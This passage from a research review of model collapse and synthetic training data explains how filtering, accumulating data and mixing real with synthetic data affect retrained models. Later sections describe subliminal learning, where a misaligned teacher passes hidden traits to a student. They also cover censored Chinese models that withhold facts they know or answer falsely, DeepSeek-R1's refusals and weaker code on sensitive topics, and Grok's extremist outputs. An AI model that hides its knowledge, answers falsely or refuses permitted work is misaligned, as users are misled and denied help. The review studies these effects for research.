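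Any fixed share of real data satisfies this condition. With batches of constant size, bₜ/Nₜ₊₁ shrinks roughly as 1/t. The real share can then fall as 1/ln t and still meet the condition, because the sum of 1/(t ln t) grows without limit, though extremely slowly. If the share falls as 1/√t, the condition fails, because the sum of 1/t^1.5 is finite.

Keeping all the old data isn't always best. If the share of real data falls as 1/√t and batches grow as t², Bakshi and Chakraborty's counting model, which discards old batches, approaches the truth. Under the same schedule, Turgeman and Tirer's pool does not meet their condition because the early errors remain in it. Keeping old data protects against runaway drift, but it also preserves mistakes that new real data could otherwise correct.

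Their results also show how slowly a model may recover. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error in the estimated mean falls as fast as it would with only real data, apart from a constant factor. If more than half is synthetic, the error falls only as N^(−2r), where N is the size of the pool and r is the fraction of each batch that is real. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. In their simulations, a pool of a million samples, 90% of them synthetic, was only about as informative as 100 real samples even though it contained about 100,000, so labels identifying the real ones would have been very valuable.

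Experiments with an image generator mostly agreed with the theory. With every mixture that included new real images, later models produced better pictures than the first model did. When the synthetic share was large, however, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict.

All three papers use models simple enough to analyse exactly, and other models can behave worse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions if the samples are large enough. It also constructs cases outside those assumptions where collapse is arbitrarily fast. Amin and colleagues studied a classifier that finds the point on a line that separates two categories. When more than half of the labels came from earlier models, a learner that simply chose the best fit to all the data could stop improving before it found that point.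 They designed other learning methods that kept improving on the same data.

### Models that learn from each other

Much of the synthetic text a developer collects comes from other companies' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network, where an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's output. They define collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. In their theory, a model avoids collapse if every model it learns from has a path back to a stable source, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes.

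A model can collapse even if one of its data sources is stable. In one example, a model learns from both a stable source and a second model that trains only on its own output. The second model collapses, and its growing errors cause the first to collapse too.

Synthetic text from another model can also contain information that a model's own training data lacks. If one company trains its model on a private collection of mathematics problems, competitors who train on that model's output may gain some of the same knowledge. Vu and colleagues found this benefit in both their theory and their experiments with language models. They also found that models trained on each other's output became more alike, so variety across the group can shrink even while individual models improve.

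### Generate, check, keep, retrain

The theories above treat synthetic data as it comes out of the model. A developer can also check it first, in a process with four steps:

1. A model generates many answers to each problem.
2. A checker tests each answer, for example by running a program or comparing a result with a known solution.
3. The developer keeps the answers that pass.
4. A model trains on them, and the process can start again.

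Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right. If a new model trains on all of them and learns their frequencies perfectly, it will also be right 40% of the time. Now suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. From 100 answers it accepts 38 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so 86% of the data that remains is right. In general, if a share q of the answers is right, and the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the share of right answers after checking is

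q′ = qa / [qa + (1 − q)b]

Bakshi and Chakraborty use the same formula for a program that tries to separate human text from synthetic text. If a equals b, as with a checker that keeps answers at random, q′ equals q and filtering only discards data. The improvement comes entirely from the difference between a and b, which is information the unfiltered answers did not contain.

A checker can recognise correct answers that it couldn't have produced, because checking is often easier than solving. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Feng and colleagues (2024) built on this difference in *Beyond Model Collapse*, training models on synthetic data to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices and to summarise news articles. Unchecked synthetic data made the models worse, but removing wrong answers or choosing the best of several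 attempts could prevent the decline.

A filter that uses only the generator's own probabilities has no outside source of information. This may be why Nakamura and colleagues gained nothing when they selected synthetic text by how predictable it was to the model that wrote it.

Checking whether a text is correct is also more useful than detecting whether a person or a model wrote it. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that the better a model imitates human writing, the harder it is for any detector to tell model text from human text. Correctness checks still work on such text; for example, a calculator can find a wrong sum.

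### Errors that pass the check

An imperfect checker does the most harm when its mistakes are systematic. In the example above, suppose that 2% of the answers contain one particular error that the checker always accepts. The other wrong answers pass 10% of the time, as before. If each new model reproduces the filtered data exactly, the shares change as follows:

| Rounds of checking and retraining | Right answers (%) | Errors the checker usually catches (%) | Error the checker always accepts (%) |
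|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 58.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 83.0 | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 0.2 | 5.5 |

Overall accuracy rises sharply, but the undetected error nearly triples. It will keep growing because the checker accepts it slightly more often than it accepts correct answers.

Keeping only the answers that pass a check can also narrow the data, even if the check catches every error. If half of the problems are easy, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, about 95% of the correct answers will be to easy problems. Training on these answers would remove much of the tail of the distribution, even though all of them are correct. A developer can avoid this by generating more attempts at the hard problems, though this takes more compute.

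A good enough filter can reduce the amount of data needed when a model is trained repeatedly on its own output. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) shows that, for exponential families, the number of samples can grow more slowly from round to round without causing collapse if the filter reliably moves the estimate closer to the truth. Such a filter is hard to find for open-ended writing, where no program can decide whether an answer is right.

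### Traits that no single example reveals

A model can pass on traits that don't show up as errors in any particular answer. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then removed any sequences that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student acquired the trait too. A misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment in the same way, and the effect also appeared with code and written reasoning.

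The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the weights that both models started with. On any given inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output changes with each weight. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

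Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher along this direction, whatever the inputs are about. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also bring its animal preferences closer to the teacher's. If the two models started with different weights, the same small change in outputs would correspond to unrelated changes in weights, and the argument would not hold.

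A filter that examines one example at a time is poorly suited to finding such a trait, because each sequence of numbers is harmless and correctly formatted, and the trait is carried by small statistical regularities across thousands of them. A reasoning test might not detect the damage either, since it affects the model's behavior or preferences. The risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on the output of a closely related one, such as an earlier version built from the same base model. Web text from an unrelated model is less likely to transmit traits this way, though it can still spread them through its explicit content.

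### Synthetic text in pre-training

Most of the loops in this section involve simple statistical models or small networks, but Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained many language models from scratch on controlled mixtures of natural and synthetic text. For the synthetic text, they compared web pages that a model had rephrased with textbook-style passages that a model had written without a source document.

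Mixing rephrased pages with ordinary web text helped models reach a given loss with less data. Rephrased pages alone had no such advantage over ordinary text. Training only on textbook-style passages made models worse at predicting many kinds of real text, especially when the training set was small. Synthetic text written by a larger model wasn't always better for training.

Training on rephrased pages showed no sign of collapse at the scales considered, whereas training on mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. The source document may explain the difference. When a model rephrases a page, the facts come from a person's writing and include rare ones that the model would seldom produce unprompted, but when it writes a textbook passage from scratch, both the facts and the wording come from its own distribution, which has gaps.

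These experiments cover a single generation of synthetic text, so they don't show the effect of models rephrasing each other's rephrasings for many rounds. Rephrasing also preserves a page's mistakes. A false page rewritten in ten ways becomes ten documents that repeat the same false claims, similar to the documents researchers produce to implant a false belief in a model.

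## Evidence from deployed models and the web

Developers take much of their training text from the web, so the output of older models can reach newer ones without anyone choosing to include it. Some companies also train chatbots to deny or avoid particular facts. If either practice does serious harm, released models might show signs of it. These signs are harder to interpret than experimental results, because outsiders rarely have a matching model trained without the suspect data to compare against.

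### How much of the web AI has written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10% of English-language web pages showed significant signs of AI authorship in July 2026. The Pew Research Center study took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that is also a common source of training text. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The researchers counted pages that scored at least 0.2, which can include human writing that an AI had substantially edited.

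Many web pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release in November 2022, the figure was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center notes that the dated pages are not a random subset.

Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, catches a share s of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share e of the human ones, the true share of AI pages is

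p = (f − e) / (s − e)

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more detailed correction of this kind to 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to August 2026. They estimated false alarms from pages collected before 2022, when the web contained almost no AI text, and misses from text known to come from models. They conclude that 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The overall share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

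These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's, since both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl. In Pew's study, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text on one benchmark. With those rates, the formula turns Pew's 10% into (10 − 1)/(72 − 1), or about 13%. To get 32.8%, we would have to assume that the detector caught only 28% of the AI pages in Pew's sample.

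Pew may have missed more, because its cutoff seems to have been stricter. Visokay and colleagues' version wrongly flagged 4.5% of early English-only pages. They also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The true share for English pages is probably between 10% and a third. Their estimate for pages with no English, 17.0%, is less reliable, because the detector caught only 36% of AI text in a multilingual benchmark.

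Estimates for new pages are higher. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classified about 35% of newly published English-language websites in the Internet Archive as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. The company Graphite analyzed 65,000 web addresses and found that AI and human articles had been roughly equal in number since November 2024 (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

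The highest figure comes from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (Law, 2025) reports that 74.2% of 900,000 new pages in April 2025 contained some AI text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. Ahrefs used its own detector and gave no error rates. It also took one page per site, which gives small sites as much weight as large ones. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but only 11.6% of pages from the most-linked.

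The share of AI text in a model's training data may differ from these figures, because developers can filter pages, favour some sites over others and reuse web snapshots from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues estimate the AI share at about 6% on US government and educational domains, compared with 29.5% on .com.

### Why rising capability is only partial evidence

Developers also use synthetic text on purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek made smaller versions of its reasoning model R1 by training existing models on R1's responses, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Microsoft says it trained its 2024 model Phi-4 mostly on synthetic data, and that the model beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on some science and mathematics tests. Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025) reports that xAI also trained Grok 3 on synthetic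 data.

Over the same period, new models have kept getting better at mathematics, programming and science. This is strong evidence against the idea that any substantial exposure to model-written text leads to general collapse. The text may still have done some harm, because developers were also improving their training methods and using more computing power, which could have hidden it.

A model's average score can also rise while it loses rare knowledge. Suppose 5% of the questions in a test concern obscure facts, and accuracy on them falls from 40% to 20%. This lowers the average by one point, but if accuracy on the other questions rises by three points, the average still goes up by almost two. Many of the most impressive gains are in mathematics and code, where developers can check synthetic answers before training on them. Those gains are weak evidence of how well a model knows obscure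 history or minority languages.

There is some evidence that what people publish with AI is less diverse. Dolezal and colleagues converted web pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar pairs of pages were. The average similarity was 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for other pages, so the AI pages were about a third more alike. Similarity was also higher in months with more AI text. This correlation is weak evidence that AI text caused the increase, because AI text grew throughout the period and other things changed too. People may also use AI more for certain subjects, which would make AI pages more alike whoever wrote them.

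The same study found no significant relationship between the amount of AI text and either factual errors or uniformity of style. But some habits of style have spread. Bestvater and colleagues found that the frequency of em dashes on pages published since ChatGPT's release doubled between early 2023 and early 2026, to 11 per 10,000 words. Phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but remain rare.

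These studies measure the web, so they show what later models may learn from but don't show what those models have lost. Researchers could test for losses directly by giving successive models from one developer the same questions about obscure facts and the same open-ended writing tasks. Even then, a decline could have other causes, such as post-training that favours a particular style.

### Models that suppress what they know

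Political falsehoods can enter a model through ordinary training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, link government control of the media to models' answers. Commercial models answered the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. A model can apparently learn both accounts and give a different one depending on the language of the question.

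Chinese developers also train models to avoid certain subjects. On 145 political questions, *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found more refusals, shorter answers and more inaccuracies in Chinese models than in models from elsewhere. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* puts the refusal rates at 30% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 3% for Western ones.

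*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to find out whether such models have lost the facts or only learned to withhold them. The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They selected the 100 that one of the models answered least accurately and kept 90 for the main test. They marked the answers against more than 1,500 facts that GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, had supplied and another model had checked.

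The smaller Qwen3 model revealed 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it revealed 73%. The new training data did not contain the missing facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

No method eliminated false answers, but simpler ones also worked. One dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" answers the question. Another filled the prompt with earlier questions and answers. Even unrelated conversations helped, so this method may work more by disrupting a habit of censorship than by encouraging honesty.

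The censored models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the censored models judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements could also often distinguish the true answers from the false ones. The censored models resemble, in this respect, the models that other researchers fine-tuned on wrong answers. But Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that produced both true and false answers over ones the models always refused, so the results may not apply to every censored subject.

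DeepSeek-R1 shows a similar split within a single response. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the 99 subjects that the model censored most often. For nearly all of them, the model's written reasoning contained more of the sensitive keywords than its final answer did.

The internal changes also appear to be limited to certain subjects. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's activations on harmless text. The two versions then still differed sharply on politically sensitive questions about China but matched on other subjects. The same procedure produced no such difference in a pair of Llama 2 models.

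### Does censorship affect other abilities?

Casademunt and colleagues did not test reasoning on unrelated subjects. CrowdStrike, a security company, came closer by asking DeepSeek-R1 to write programs for 50 tasks while varying one irrelevant detail, such as who the program was for. The model's code had security flaws in 19% of cases without any added detail, and in 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

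Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an extreme result, and there is some statistical support for this. Each version of the instructions produced 250 programs (50 tasks, five attempts each). If we treat these as independent, the difference of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.2 standard errors. One or two of the 120 altered versions would show a rise that large by chance. However, CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, which are harder to explain by chance.

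CrowdStrike suggests emergent misalignment as the cause but says it lacks the information to test this. Under this explanation, political training taught the model to associate these groups with something bad, and the association then affected its code. If the effect is real, it appears only when the prompt mentions a sensitive subject, so it isn't a general loss of programming ability. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full solution in its reasoning.

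The AI company Perplexity trained DeepSeek-R1 further to remove its censorship of politically sensitive questions. According to the model card, the resulting model, *R1 1776*, performed on par with the original in mathematics and reasoning. If the censorship had been suppressing these abilities, removing it might have improved them. The result is only weak evidence that the censorship did no harm, because the further training could have caused small losses that cancelled out a gain, or the original damage could have been permanent. A better test would compare one model just before and just after its censorship training.

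### Grok's training plan and its instructions

In June 2025, Musk announced a plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain the model on the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* reports that he wanted to add missing information and delete errors because he thought models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". He also asked users for "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true.

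Musk's plan amounts to training on synthetic data checked by Grok. This could improve the data if Grok corrected more errors than it introduced. But if Grok held a false belief, it might change the same true statement in thousands of documents. The rewritten text would then repeat one consistent falsehood, which a model learns more readily than scattered mistakes. Musk's announcement describes an intention, so it is not evidence of what such training does.

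Grok's public failures in 2025 mostly involved its instructions. In February, an xAI employee changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives with every conversation) so that Grok would ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorised. In May, according to PolitiFact, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked and produced Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for the replies about South Africa.

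In July, Grok praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a software update on 7 July had accidentally added outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours. One was not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. The update also made Grok more likely to follow extremist posts by users. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

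Musk's own comments suggest that training was partly responsible. In a post on 12 July, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem by using the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model.

A system prompt changes the text a model responds to, not its weights, so these episodes aren't evidence that training on false beliefs damages a model. Training determines how a model reacts to an instruction, and Grok must have learned how to write antisemitic posts from its training data, but a model could also learn that from accurate descriptions of extremism alone. Running the same weights with and without the outdated instructions would show how much of the behaviour came from the prompt.
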